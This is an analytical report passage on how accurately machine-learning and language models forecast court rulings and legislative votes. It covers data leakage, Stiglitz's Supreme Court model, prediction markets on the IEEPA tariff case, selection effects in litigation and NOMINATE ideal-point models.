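The legal technology researcher Masha Medvedeva and her colleagues made this criticism systematically. They distinguish forecasting, which uses only documents available before a decision, from finding or inferring the outcome in a text written afterwards. According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), Medvedeva and McBride argued in 2023 that relatively few studies of "judgment prediction" actually forecast anything. Medvedeva and colleagues had also found that performance fell when they replaced the Strasbourg judgments with documents written before the rulings. Watson and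 colleagues point out that removing leakage may not explain the whole drop, since early documents can also lack facts that later influence the judges.

An earlier paper by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), shows how much accuracy depends on the test design, even when the texts are the same. Their model averaged 75% accuracy when training and test cases came from the same years, but between 58% and 68% when it was trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. A version that used only the judges' surnames reached 65%.

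The model in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) takes final judgments as its input, so it can't assess applications still waiting for one. The paper nevertheless suggests that the Strasbourg court could use a model to find applications in its backlog with a high chance of success and deal with them first.

Results from India suggest that the text of a judgment can reveal a lot about its outcome. In *ILDC for CJPE* (2021), Malik and colleagues collected about 35,000 Indian Supreme Court cases and removed the final decision from each text. Their best model inferred 78% of the outcomes correctly, and legal experts inferred 94%. The American experts of 2002, who had no judgment to read, got 59% of their cases right. The courts and tasks differ, but Indian rulings are unlikely to be so much easier to foresee that this alone explains the gap.

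Watson and colleagues tried to measure this effect using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal claims. The models' only input was a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both of which a language model had extracted from the judgment. They prompted the language model to leave the outcome out of the summaries, but expert readers still found hints of it in 26% of the test claims. The models did better on those claims than on the rest.

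The researchers then had a language model search 5,000 three-word phrases for hints about the outcome, and it flagged 200, including "respondents failed to". A simple model that used only these phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who read the same summaries. Yet when they removed the phrases and retrained the model on everything else, its performance hardly fell.

Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful information after researchers remove the obvious hints about the outcome. This is encouraging for research but weaker evidence about forecasting. In a check of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the language model only 53% of the time about which ones revealed the outcome, so other hints may well have remained. The facts in the summaries also came from a judgment. An incumbent choosing a political step has no judgment to work from, so the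 drop in accuracy in Medvedeva's tests is more relevant than the 79% that Aletras and colleagues reported.

### A model trained on the current Justices

Stiglitz used the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, all of which exist before the Court rules. Stiglitz fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available language model, by training it further on votes to reverse or affirm since 2010, when Justice Elena Kagan joined the Court. Including the test term, the data covered about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes.

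Whole case files contain too much irrelevant detail, so Stiglitz first had other language models summarize them. The summaries included the legal stakes, the consequences of adopting one rule over another, and how often and how critically each Justice questioned each side. The fine-tuned model then used the summary to estimate the probability that a given Justice would vote to reverse.

Stiglitz trained the model on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term, which began in October 2024. Meta had released the base model, Llama 3.1, that July, so it couldn't have memorised the rulings. But language models also prepared the summaries, and if any of them had been trained on the rulings, their summaries might have contained hints of the outcome.

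Stiglitz used Monte Carlo simulation to turn nine probabilities into a forecast for the case. A computer draws a vote for each Justice from that Justice's probability, records which side has a majority and repeats this many times. The case forecast is the share of runs that end in a reversal. Suppose three Justices each have a 90% chance of voting to reverse, three have a 60% chance and three have a 20% chance. If they vote independently, the Court reverses in about 69% of the runs. If the three in the middle always vote together, the figure falls to 62%. Real Justices influence one another, so even good forecasts of each vote can produce a poor forecast of the outcome.

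Stiglitz also ran the older methods on the 2024 term, which allows a direct comparison.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Random forest, all original information | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, only what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Decision trees, adapted from the 2002 contest | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

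The crowd predicted more votes correctly, while Stiglitz's model predicted more outcomes correctly. The crowd had an advantage because players could follow the news and revise their predictions until just before a ruling, whereas the model made its forecast when oral argument ended. The model would have done worse without the argument transcripts.

The model predicted 46 of the 56 test cases correctly, five more than always guessing "reverse" would have. According to Stiglitz's scores, it predicted nine affirmances and was right about seven, so it gained seven cases over that benchmark and lost two. It missed the other eight of the term's 15 affirmances. Those eight errors are the harmful ones for a government that has lost in a lower court and appealed, because they lead it to expect a reversal that doesn't come.

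With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 82% is wide, running from about 70% to 90%, and includes both the naive benchmark and the crowd's score. Stiglitz also urges caution because of the small sample, and notes that the Court's membership and the political climate can change from one term to the next. Results for particular areas of law are even less certain because they rest on fewer cases. The model got 11 of 12 cases on judicial power right but only 6 of 10 on criminal procedure.

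The model had a Brier score of 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. A forecaster who knew only the base rates, and always gave a 65% chance of reversal for votes and 73% for cases, would have scored about 0.23 and 0.20, so the model improved on these scores by about a quarter and a fifth. Stiglitz instead compares the vote score with the 0.35 of a forecaster who is certain of a reversal every time.

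Stiglitz measured calibration separately, with the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the event happened, calculated within bands such as 60% to 70% and weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. The error was 0.058 for votes, so the stated probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. For cases it was 0.09, although the 56 cases fell into only three bands. An average error of nine points is too large for an incumbent who will act only if the risk of defeat is below 5%.

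The test also left out the emergency docket, where the model would have less material to work with and the Justices apply different legal standards. The 82% figure may therefore not hold for those cases.

### General models and ideological splits

Fine-tuning takes data and expertise, but anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot how the Court will rule. *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023), an early experiment that fell between these two approaches, trained nine GPT models, each on one Justice's opinions, and tested them together on 96 cases. They did better than random guessing, but that is a weak baseline because always predicting the same outcome would be right about two thirds of the time.

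Newer models do better than that without special training. In *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, Stiglitz, Haim and colleagues (2026) prompted several general models to predict cases from the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of the cases right, slightly fewer than the human crowd.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, were more sceptical about such figures. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. Newer models have since replaced all four. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington argue that ordinary scores overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from knowing how the Justices usually divide, and little from analysing the case.

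Suppose a model always predicts that the US Supreme Court's six Republican appointees will vote for the conservative side and its three Democratic appointees against it. If the Court rules unanimously for the conservative side, the model gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right. If the Court splits along ideological lines, it gets everything right. It gets the outcome wrong only when the conservative side loses, so it could score well over a term without using the legal arguments at all.

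Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds. An incumbent's attempts to gain power are likely to lead to such cases. A model with this bias will tend to overestimate the incumbent's chances when most of the judges share the incumbent's politics, and underestimate them when most of the judges oppose the incumbent.

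Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, found the same tendency a term earlier. In Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, she describes giving the briefs from each case of the 2024 term to a popular, unnamed AI model.

| Division of the Court, 2024 term | Model's forecasts | Actual rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 21% | 42% |
| 6–3 | 42% | 15% |

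Isgur concludes that language models are very bad at predicting the Court's decisions. Her figures don't fully support this, because they measure how the Justices divided, not who won. A model that predicts a 6–3 reversal when the Court reverses 9–0 still predicts the winner correctly. She blames the news coverage that models learn from, citing a study that found the use of terms such as "liberal" and "Republican" in reports on the Court tripled between 1980 and 2023.

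Counting the conservative justices isn't enough to predict a ruling. A forecaster who expected the Supreme Court's six Republican appointees to all side with President Trump would have been wrong about both the National Guard deployment to Illinois and his worldwide tariffs. The Court ruled against him 6–3 in each case. Justice Kavanaugh voted against Trump on the deployment and for him on the tariffs, while Justice Gorsuch did the opposite. The other seven justices voted the same way in both cases.

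Researchers have also recorded forecasts before a ruling. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, June 2026) published three predictions for *Chatrie v. United States*. The police had used a geofence warrant, which made Google hand over location data for phones near a bank robbery. The data led them to Okello Chatrie, who argued that the search was unconstitutional. Three AI platforms for lawyers, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, each simulated the Court's decision once, using the same briefs, court records and argument transcript.

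All three predicted that the Court would reverse the lower court on the ground that the search was unconstitutional or lacked enough judicial oversight. Two predicted a 5–4 vote and one predicted 7–2, because they differed on Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett. The forecasts were bold in some respects, since 14 of the 15 appeals judges had voted to uphold the lower court's refusal to exclude the evidence. According to Feldman, the Associated Press had also reported after the argument that the Justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants.

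The Supreme Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search. The platforms correctly predicted the direction on that question, although the press report had suggested the opposite, but none predicted the exact vote. The result is weak evidence of their general accuracy. Always guessing "reverse" would have led to the same overall prediction, and the National Law Review article itself warns that one run on one case can't establish reliability. The test is useful mainly because the platforms made their predictions before the ruling, so they couldn't have looked it up.

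### When a model already knows the ruling

The date of a ruling matters when testing a language model, because these models are trained on huge collections of text that include news reports and judgments. A model tested on an old case may reproduce the outcome from its training data, even if the researchers give it only documents from before the ruling. Newer models may have been trained on more past rulings.

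Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten models from 2026 the facts and the main legal question of 110 Supreme Court cases, all decided in June 2025 or earlier. The models had no information about the judges, but their answers matched the Court's 91% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97%. Always choosing the more frequent answer would have been right 57% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled the rulings rather than predicting them.

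Their main experiment made it harder for models to score well by recalling the ruling. For each case, the models had to predict the answers of two judges, the one who wrote the Court's opinion and the one who wrote the dissent. A model that relies only on recall of the ruling gets one of the two right, and so scores 50%. The researchers then described each judge anonymously, using 14 features drawn from earlier opinions, such as whether the judge follows a law's text or its purpose. Average accuracy rose to 62%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%.

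Recent models can therefore make some use of a judge's legal outlook. But memory seems to have influenced their answers, since they were right for 83% of majority authors and only 41% of dissenters. Some models may also have recognised a Justice from the description. The average gain of 12 points over the 50% baseline is a better guide to their skill on this task than the 91%, although it doesn't measure how well they would forecast new cases.

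Other evidence suggests that memory matters less. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.5-35B for the probability that the petitioner would win in 100 recent Supreme Court cases, and told it to use only what was known before the ruling. They then split its explanations into separate claims, checked when each claim could first have been known, and estimated how much each had influenced the forecast.

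The model had a Brier score of 0.185, and 0.187 when it also reviewed its own reasoning for later information. Searching the web with a date filter improved the score only to 0.165, even though claims based on later information then accounted for about a third of the influence on its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked information adds little in legal forecasting because earlier cases and other legitimate sources already contain most of what a model needs.

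The two studies may both be right. Qwen3.5-35B is smaller than the leading models and may remember fewer rulings. Zhang and colleagues' method also examines only the reasons a model gives, and a remembered outcome could affect the model's probability without being mentioned in those reasons. In any case, 0.185 isn't a large improvement on giving every petitioner the same chance. If petitioners won two thirds of these cases, a forecast of two thirds every time would have scored about 0.22.

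Web search can also reveal the answer. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues examined 393 forecasting questions on various subjects. They limited Google searches to pages from before a given date, but for 41% of the questions at least one page still revealed the answer directly. This happens because websites update old pages, add links to newer stories and give unreliable dates. When forecasting, a model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with documents that strongly hinted at or revealed the answers.

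The most trustworthy tests of current models are therefore those that record forecasts before the ruling. Stiglitz has begun posting live predictions for the 2025 term in a public research log.

### Ordinary lawsuits

Many challenges to a government's measures never get past the lower courts. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of forecasting in those courts that avoids leakage. Its dataset contains 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. After each filing, a model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point.

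The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. For each filing, the model found similar cases that had ended before the current one began and calculated how often the plaintiffs had won. It also used facts such as the area of law, the type of each party, and the past record of the judge and law firms. It combined these inputs using boosted decision trees.

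The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test cases. That is a clearer lead over the naive benchmark than Stiglitz's model had, although the figures are hard to compare because there were three possible outcomes here. Basic facts about the case gave 58% accuracy on their own, and details of the arguments, similar cases, judges and lawyers added only three points.

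A small group of forecasts was much more reliable than the average. When the model gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave more than a 90% chance of losing, it was right 95% of the time. An incumbent looking for safe steps would value such forecasts, but only about one filing in 20 produced one. The additional information did not improve forecasts for the hardest cases at all. After Lera and colleagues accounted for difficult cases lasting longer, they found that forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on.

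These were mainly private disputes over matters such as injuries, contracts and employment. Cases involving the government were somewhat easier to predict than those between companies, but they weren't necessarily challenges to government policy. The best predictor was the outcome of similar earlier cases. A new kind of decree has few or no close precedents, unlike a familiar measure such as the routine dismissal of an official, which may have many.

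## Are court forecasts good enough before the step is taken, and when the case is close?

An incumbent planning a decree has to forecast a ruling in a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 82% of one term's US Supreme Court cases, but it made its forecasts after the Justices had questioned both sides in public. The more its accuracy depends on information that a planner doesn't have, the less useful such a model would be at the planning stage.

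### Forecasting without oral argument

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without the argument transcripts and ran both versions on the 2024 term. Without the transcripts, accuracy fell from 74% to 70% for votes and from 82% to 71% for cases. The second version therefore did slightly worse on cases than someone who always guessed that the Court would reverse the lower court. The published scores imply these counts:

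| | With argument | Without argument | Always "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases predicted correctly | 46 of 56 (82%) | 40 of 56 (71%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| Predicted reversals that came true | 39 of 47 (83%) | 37 of 49 (76%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| Affirmances the forecaster foresaw | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

When a government has lost in the lower court and appealed, a predicted reversal means it is expected to win. With the transcripts, 8 of 47 such predictions were wrong, or about one in six. Without them, 12 of 49 were wrong, or about one in four. The base rate alone would have put the government's risk of losing at 27%, so a favourable forecast made without the transcripts would have lowered that estimate by less than three percentage points.

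A government that won in the lower court needs the Supreme Court to affirm. Without the transcripts, the model predicted only seven affirmances and was wrong about four of them.

The two versions differ by only six cases, so some of the gap may be due to chance. But earlier research also suggests that questions at oral argument reveal a lot about the outcome. Chief Justice John Roberts once examined 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. Stiglitz points out that such a figure can exaggerate the value of oral argument, because many of those outcomes might have been predictable from the case files.

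The transcripts raised the model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but made almost no difference for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Without the transcripts, the model predicted only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes correctly. An incumbent who depends on all or most of the Court's six Republican appointees would very much want to know how Gorsuch will vote.

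Even the version without transcripts used far more information than a planner has, including the lower court's decision and the briefs. It predicted whether the Court would reverse or affirm, which makes sense only once a lower court has ruled. Before taking a step, an incumbent doesn't know who will sue, which judges will hear the case first or which arguments the challengers will choose. For measures as contested as those the Supreme Court hears, the model's accuracy would probably be below 71% if a planner used it.

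### The tariff case

*Learning Resources v. Trump* shows how late a useful forecast can arrive. In early 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. Small businesses and a group of states sued, arguing that the power to regulate imports didn't include the power to tax them.

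Thousands of people bet on the outcome through the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 40 cents, traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 40%.

| Date | Event | Traders' estimate of a government win |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump announces tariffs on Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods | No market yet |
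| April 2025 | Tariffs of at least 10% on nearly all countries take effect | No market yet |
| May 2025 | Two courts rule that IEEPA doesn't authorise the tariffs | No market yet |
| August 2025 | An appeals court agrees but leaves the tariffs in force | No market yet |
| September to October 2025 | The Supreme Court takes the case and both sides file briefs | Roughly 40–50% |
| November 5, 2025 | Oral argument | About 25% afterwards |
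| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariffs, 6–3 | 24% that morning |

After three courts had ruled against the government, the market odds of a government win settled at 40–50%. The briefs set out each side's full legal case but hardly moved the odds. They began to fall while the government's lawyer was speaking on November 5, and briefly reached 18% on Polymarket before the challengers' lawyer had begun. According to Fox Business' *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%*, Kalshi's odds dropped by 20 points. Early in 2026 traders raised the odds to around 35%, then lowered them again. Benzinga's *$130 Billion On The Line* (2026) put Polymarket's odds at 24% on the morning of the ruling.

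Experts didn't agree before the argument either. *Trade and legal experts see up to 80% odds* (Ma, 2025) reported estimates of up to an 80% chance that Trump would lose. Elizabeth Prelogar, Solicitor General under President Biden, called the case a coin toss, according to *Why the Supreme Court may choose to uphold Trump's tariffs* (Lazarus, 2025). Five days before the argument, *As the Supreme Court Hears Arguments on Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (Tucker, 2025) called a 9–0 decision plausible in either direction. The most pessimistic experts came closest, but the White House could not have known in advance which ones to believe.

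One result can't show that 45% was a bad estimate, since events with a 45% chance fail to happen more often than not. But the estimate was little help to anyone deciding how far to go. The clearest signal came seven months after the broadest tariffs took effect, and even then traders gave the government about a one-in-four chance of winning.

Questions from the bench can also mislead, as they misled the press in *Chatrie*. They were a better guide in the voting-rights case *Louisiana v. Callais*. Feldman notes that press reports after the argument in that case correctly predicted the direction of the ruling.

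The earlier rulings could have misled the administration about what to change. The appeals court objected to tariffs that were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". A planner might have concluded that lower rates with an end date would survive, although four judges in the majority thought that IEEPA authorised no tariffs. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the four judges' view in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Smaller tariffs might have attracted fewer lawsuits, but IEEPA couldn't have justified them either. The administration needed to rely on a different law, and a model that estimated risk from the size of the tariffs would not have shown this.

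### Close votes and uncertain outcomes

The Justices' vote margin does not always reflect how hard the outcome was to predict. Stiglitz compared the model's accuracy with that of the FantasySCOTUS crowd at different vote margins, this time giving the model the argument transcripts.

| Vote | Cases | Model | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
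| 6–3 | 9 | 89% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the vote gets closer. Both the model and the crowd did worst on 7–2 decisions. Stiglitz suggests that lopsided decisions can be hard to predict because they often concern technical questions on which the Justices have no strong views beforehand. The Justices may also decide the case on a side issue, such as whether the court had jurisdiction. The 6–3 decisions, by contrast, often followed the familiar split between Republican and Democratic appointees.

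The model predicted 75% of the 5–4 decisions correctly, the same result as always guessing "reverse." It got all six reversals right and both affirmances wrong.

The 87% accuracy figure for unanimous decisions may be too high. It means three errors in 23 cases, but Stiglitz lists five unanimous affirmances that the model predicted as reversals. If the list is right, accuracy was at most 78%.

The margin is also unknown until the Court rules, so a planner can't use it to decide which forecasts to trust. The model's confidence is available earlier, and its forecasts were right whenever that confidence was at least 75%. That is the best evidence that an incumbent could rely on some forecasts, even if most are too uncertain.

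Such forecasts were probably uncommon. The model's estimates of the chance of reversal averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about 14 of the 56 were at or above 75%, and almost none favoured affirmance with the same confidence. Even if all 14 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. An incumbent would need to see about 60 correct forecasts of this kind in a row to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 5%.

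An incumbent also needs to predict the Justices who might break with their usual allies. The model did best on Sotomayor and Jackson, two of the Court's three Democratic appointees, predicting 86% of their votes correctly. Its accuracy for the six Republican appointees ranged from 67% for Alito to 77% for Roberts. These differences are uncertain because each rests on fewer than 60 votes. Still, when a president needs five of those six appointees, predicting Sotomayor's vote is much less useful than predicting the vote of Roberts, Barrett or Gorsuch, who all joined the majority against the tariffs.

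### The most predictable cases

Some results are more encouraging for an incumbent. The model got 11 of 12 judicial-power cases right, as well as all eight civil-rights cases and all three due-process cases. For four other comparisons, the published scores also show how many cases always guessing "reverse" would have got right.

| Area of law | Cases | Model correct | Always "reverse" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
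| Judicial power | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| First Amendment | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Economic activity | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 6 | 6 |

In criminal procedure and economic activity, the model did no better than always predicting reversal, because it predicted reversal in all 16 cases. In judicial-power cases, it got two more right than that rule would have. Judicial-power cases mostly concern the courts' own authority, such as who may sue and which decisions judges may review. Governments often win or lose on those grounds, so the result could matter to an incumbent. But none of the groups consists of disputes over presidential power, and a dozen cases from one term are too few to show that accuracy would stay near 92%.

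The model also did well in June, at the end of the term, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings. It got 90% of that month's cases right, compared with 67% of those decided between March and May. Stiglitz concludes that many June cases are politically contentious but not hard to predict, because the Justices divide along established lines. Josh Blackman gave a similar explanation for fading interest in FantasySCOTUS on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), writing that with the newer appointees, fewer votes are in doubt in most cases.

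If Stiglitz and Blackman are right, court forecasts may be most accurate in the kind of case an incumbent's boldest steps produce. That would be a serious objection to the idea that courts are too unpredictable for an incumbent to plan around.

Two major cases from June 2026 partly support the objection. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) published forecasts in late May from SCOTUSbot, an AI tool that models each Justice from votes, speeches and writings. SCOTUSbot correctly predicted that Trump would lose on birthright citizenship and that he would win the right to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, even though the magazine thought existing law favoured her.

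On birthright citizenship, however, SCOTUSbot predicted an 8–1 defeat, and the actual vote was 6–3. Someone planning a narrower order would have learned from the forecast that Trump would lose, but not that the constitutional argument was one vote short of a majority. That omission matters more for deciding how far to go next than the correct prediction of the winner.

These successful forecasts also came late. The Economist published its forecasts after the Court had heard both cases, and Stiglitz's 90% for June depended on argument transcripts. The pattern may not hold from year to year. When Stillwell and Harrington tested general-purpose models on the following term, the models predicted too many ideological splits in politically prominent cases. A planner cannot tell from either result whether a new dispute will follow the usual lines or be decided on an unexpected technical point.

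### Which disputes reach a judgment

Past cases are a selected sample of legal disputes. In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed the influential explanation that the two sides usually settle when both can see who will win, so the cases that reach a judgment tend to be those either side could win.

Suppose an employee sues for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If both sides think the employee has a 90% chance of winning, the employee expects to gain $80,000 from a trial and the employer expects to lose $100,000, so both prefer any settlement between those amounts to a trial. If the employee instead estimates the chance at 70% and the employer estimates it at 40%, the employee wants at least $60,000 but the employer will pay no more than $50,000, so they go to trial. Such disagreements are most likely when the facts lie near the legal line, because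 a small difference in how the two sides see the facts then changes who they expect to win.

Priest and Klein inferred that plaintiffs would win about half of the cases that go to trial, wherever the law draws the line. If judges become more favourable to employees, employers settle more of the claims they now expect to lose. The claims that still go to trial lie near the new line, so the win rate may hardly change. A planner therefore can't tell where the line is from how often governments win alone.

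Disputes over government measures rarely end in a cash settlement, but similar choices affect which cases courts decide. Opponents seldom spend money challenging a measure that is plainly lawful. Governments withdraw some measures they can't defend and choose which defeats to appeal. An invented example shows how much this can distort the base rate. Suppose a government issues 1,000 measures.

| Type of measure | Issued | Chance of falling if challenged | Challenged | Struck down |
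|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.5% on average | 100 | 41 |

A model trained on the 100 rulings would learn a base rate of 41%. That greatly overstates the risk for a routine measure and understates it for a doubtful one. To correct the estimate, researchers need information about the 900 measures that nobody challenged, which court records don't contain.

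Stiglitz used the model's probabilities to test Priest and Klein's hypothesis on the Supreme Court. The model forecast a near-certain win for either side in few cases, and most forecasts put the chance of reversal at or somewhat above 50%. Stiglitz takes this as support for the hypothesis, after allowing for the Justices' tendency to choose cases they want to reverse. The evidence is indirect, because a calibrated model that couldn't distinguish between cases would give them all a middling probability, even if well-informed lawyers knew who would win.

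The hypothesis also assumes that both sides can predict reasonably well and have similar amounts at stake. A criminal defendant facing prison may pursue a weak appeal that a company would drop. An incumbent may defend a weak measure for its political value or because it stays in force during the case. So the mix of government cases could change when a new incumbent takes office, even if the judges and the law stay the same.

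### Measures unlike past ones

A measure designed to test a limit often has no close precedent. Suppose courts have upheld every emergency decree of up to 90 days and struck down every decree of 365 days, and nobody has tried anything in between. One model could place the limit at 91 days and another at 364. Both would fit every past ruling, but they would predict opposite rulings on a decree of 200 days.

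A lack of precedent can influence the ruling. In almost half a century, no president before Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, saw this as a sign that Trump had exceeded the powers Congress had granted. Three other Justices reached the same result by ordinary interpretation of the law, without relying on that reasoning. A model that treated the missing precedents only as a gap in its data would have left out one of the arguments against the tariffs.

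Old rulings can mislead in the other direction when judges are ready to abandon them. Stiglitz thinks a model would probably have predicted defeat for the families who challenged school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, because the Court had avoided the central question only a few years earlier. Their lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, had doubts too. But SCOTUSbot's correct forecast on the Federal Trade Commission shows that models can predict some reversals of precedent. Conservative lawyers and judges had criticised the 1935 precedent for decades, so there was plenty of written evidence that it was in danger, but a model would have no such evidence for a legal argument that nobody had made before.

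### What a win or a loss leaves out

Most court models predict whether judges will reverse or affirm, but that outcome doesn't always show whether an incumbent's policy survived. The tariff decision covered two lawsuits that the government had lost in lower courts. The Supreme Court affirmed one ruling and vacated the other because the businesses had sued in the wrong court. A dataset that records only these outcomes would count one loss and one win for the government, even though a single opinion covering both cases rejected its tariffs.

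The government can also win without any judge finding its measure lawful. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Court reversed a ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because the challengers had no right to judicial review. An incumbent who took this ruling as approval of the commission's action could be surprised if someone with the right to sue challenged a similar measure.

Forecasting questions also handle partial outcomes poorly. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 August 2026, will the Supreme Court rule* (2025) asked whether the Court would find all of Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs unlawful under IEEPA or the Constitution. The answer would have been "No" whether the government won clearly or the Court sent the case back without deciding. In early February 2026, traders on a small play-money market, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] How will the Supreme Court rule on Trump's tariffs*, gave a 24%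 chance that the Court would uphold the tariffs, 29% that it would reject them and 43% that the ruling would be mixed. The 24% matched Polymarket's figure, but a mixed ruling could also have left the administration with a substantial part of its policy.

Someone planning the tariffs would also have needed to forecast the remedy. By the day of the ruling, about $133 billion was at stake. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the result of the US Supreme Court* gave a 31% chance to a defeat with at least some refunds and a 15% chance to a defeat without refunds. The ruling didn't end the dispute over refunds, and Nintendo's American subsidiary sued for its money back two weeks later.

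The government gained from delay because, as Krugman noted in *Trump Tariff Trouble*, the tariffs stayed in place after it had lost twice in court. But every additional month also increased the refunds it might owe, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Oral Arguments Over Trump's Tariffs* pointed out. Judges might hesitate to undo a policy after so much money has changed hands, or they might rule sooner to stop the refunds from growing. A forecast of who will win doesn't show which consideration will matter more to them.

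How much the loss mattered depended on what the administration could do next. The analysts in *Analysts see ‘coin toss’ odds for Supreme Court tariff suit* (LaRoss, 2025) gave the challengers a slight edge, partly because Trump could quickly replace the tariffs under other laws. On that view, the alternatives made a defeat more likely and less damaging. An economist quoted by Fortune (2025) expected a loss to be only a temporary setback.

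According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ruling removed the legal basis for many of the tariffs imposed over the previous year. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists others that rested on separate laws, including duties on many Chinese imports. The average US tariff rate had risen from 2.5% in January 2025 to an estimated 27% in April 2025. In July 2026, five months after the ruling, it was still 12.1%.

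## How accurately can models predict legislators' votes and defections?

Models often predict 80% to 90% of individual votes in a legislature correctly, a higher share than most models of the US Supreme Court. Legislators vote in public, often hundreds of times a year, and mostly with their party, so a forecaster has plenty of data and can start by assuming that each member will follow the party. An incumbent with a majority already knows that most of the party will vote loyally and needs to know which few members will defect, but published tests rarely report how well a model identifies them.

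### Placing legislators on a line

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published NOMINATE, the best-known model of legislative voting, in 1985. It is an ideal-point model, which places each legislator on a line, usually interpreted as left to right. For each roll call, or recorded vote, it places two points on the same line, one for the policy if the bill passes and one for the policy if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the outcome closer to them.

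Reutter, Toro and colleagues (2025), in *B-Call*, describe how NOMINATE turns distance into a probability. An outcome's appeal to a legislator falls along a bell-shaped curve as it gets further away, and a random shock stands for everything else that might affect the vote. If *x* is the legislator's position, *y* the policy if the bill passes and *n* the policy if it fails, a one-dimensional version is:

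P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [exp(−w²(x − y)²/2) − exp(−w²(x − n)²/2)]))

The number *β* sets how much position matters compared with the random shock, and *w* sets how quickly a policy's appeal falls with distance. Suppose *β* is 15, *w* is 0.5 and a bill would move policy from −0.5 to 0.5. A legislator at 0.6 then has an 89% chance of voting yes, one at 0.1 has a 59% chance and one at −0.6 has an 11% chance. A legislator at 0, halfway between the two policies, is equally likely to vote either way.

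A computer estimates these positions by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, so legislators who nearly always vote alike end up close together. The method can fill in an absent member's vote, but it can't forecast votes on a new bill by itself, because it can't place the bill until somebody has voted on it (Gerrish and Blei, 2011, *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text*). A related method in *Community Structure in the United States House of Representatives* correctly classified 92.8% of individual votes in the 2001–2002 House, but it had positioned the members using those same votes.

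Poole and Rosenthal compared their model with a rule that every legislator votes for the winning side. If a bill passes 60–40, the rule makes 40 errors. A model that makes 12 errors has removed 28 of those 40, or 70%. This is a stricter test than raw accuracy, which would be 88%. However, a forecaster couldn't use the rule, because the winning side isn't known in advance.

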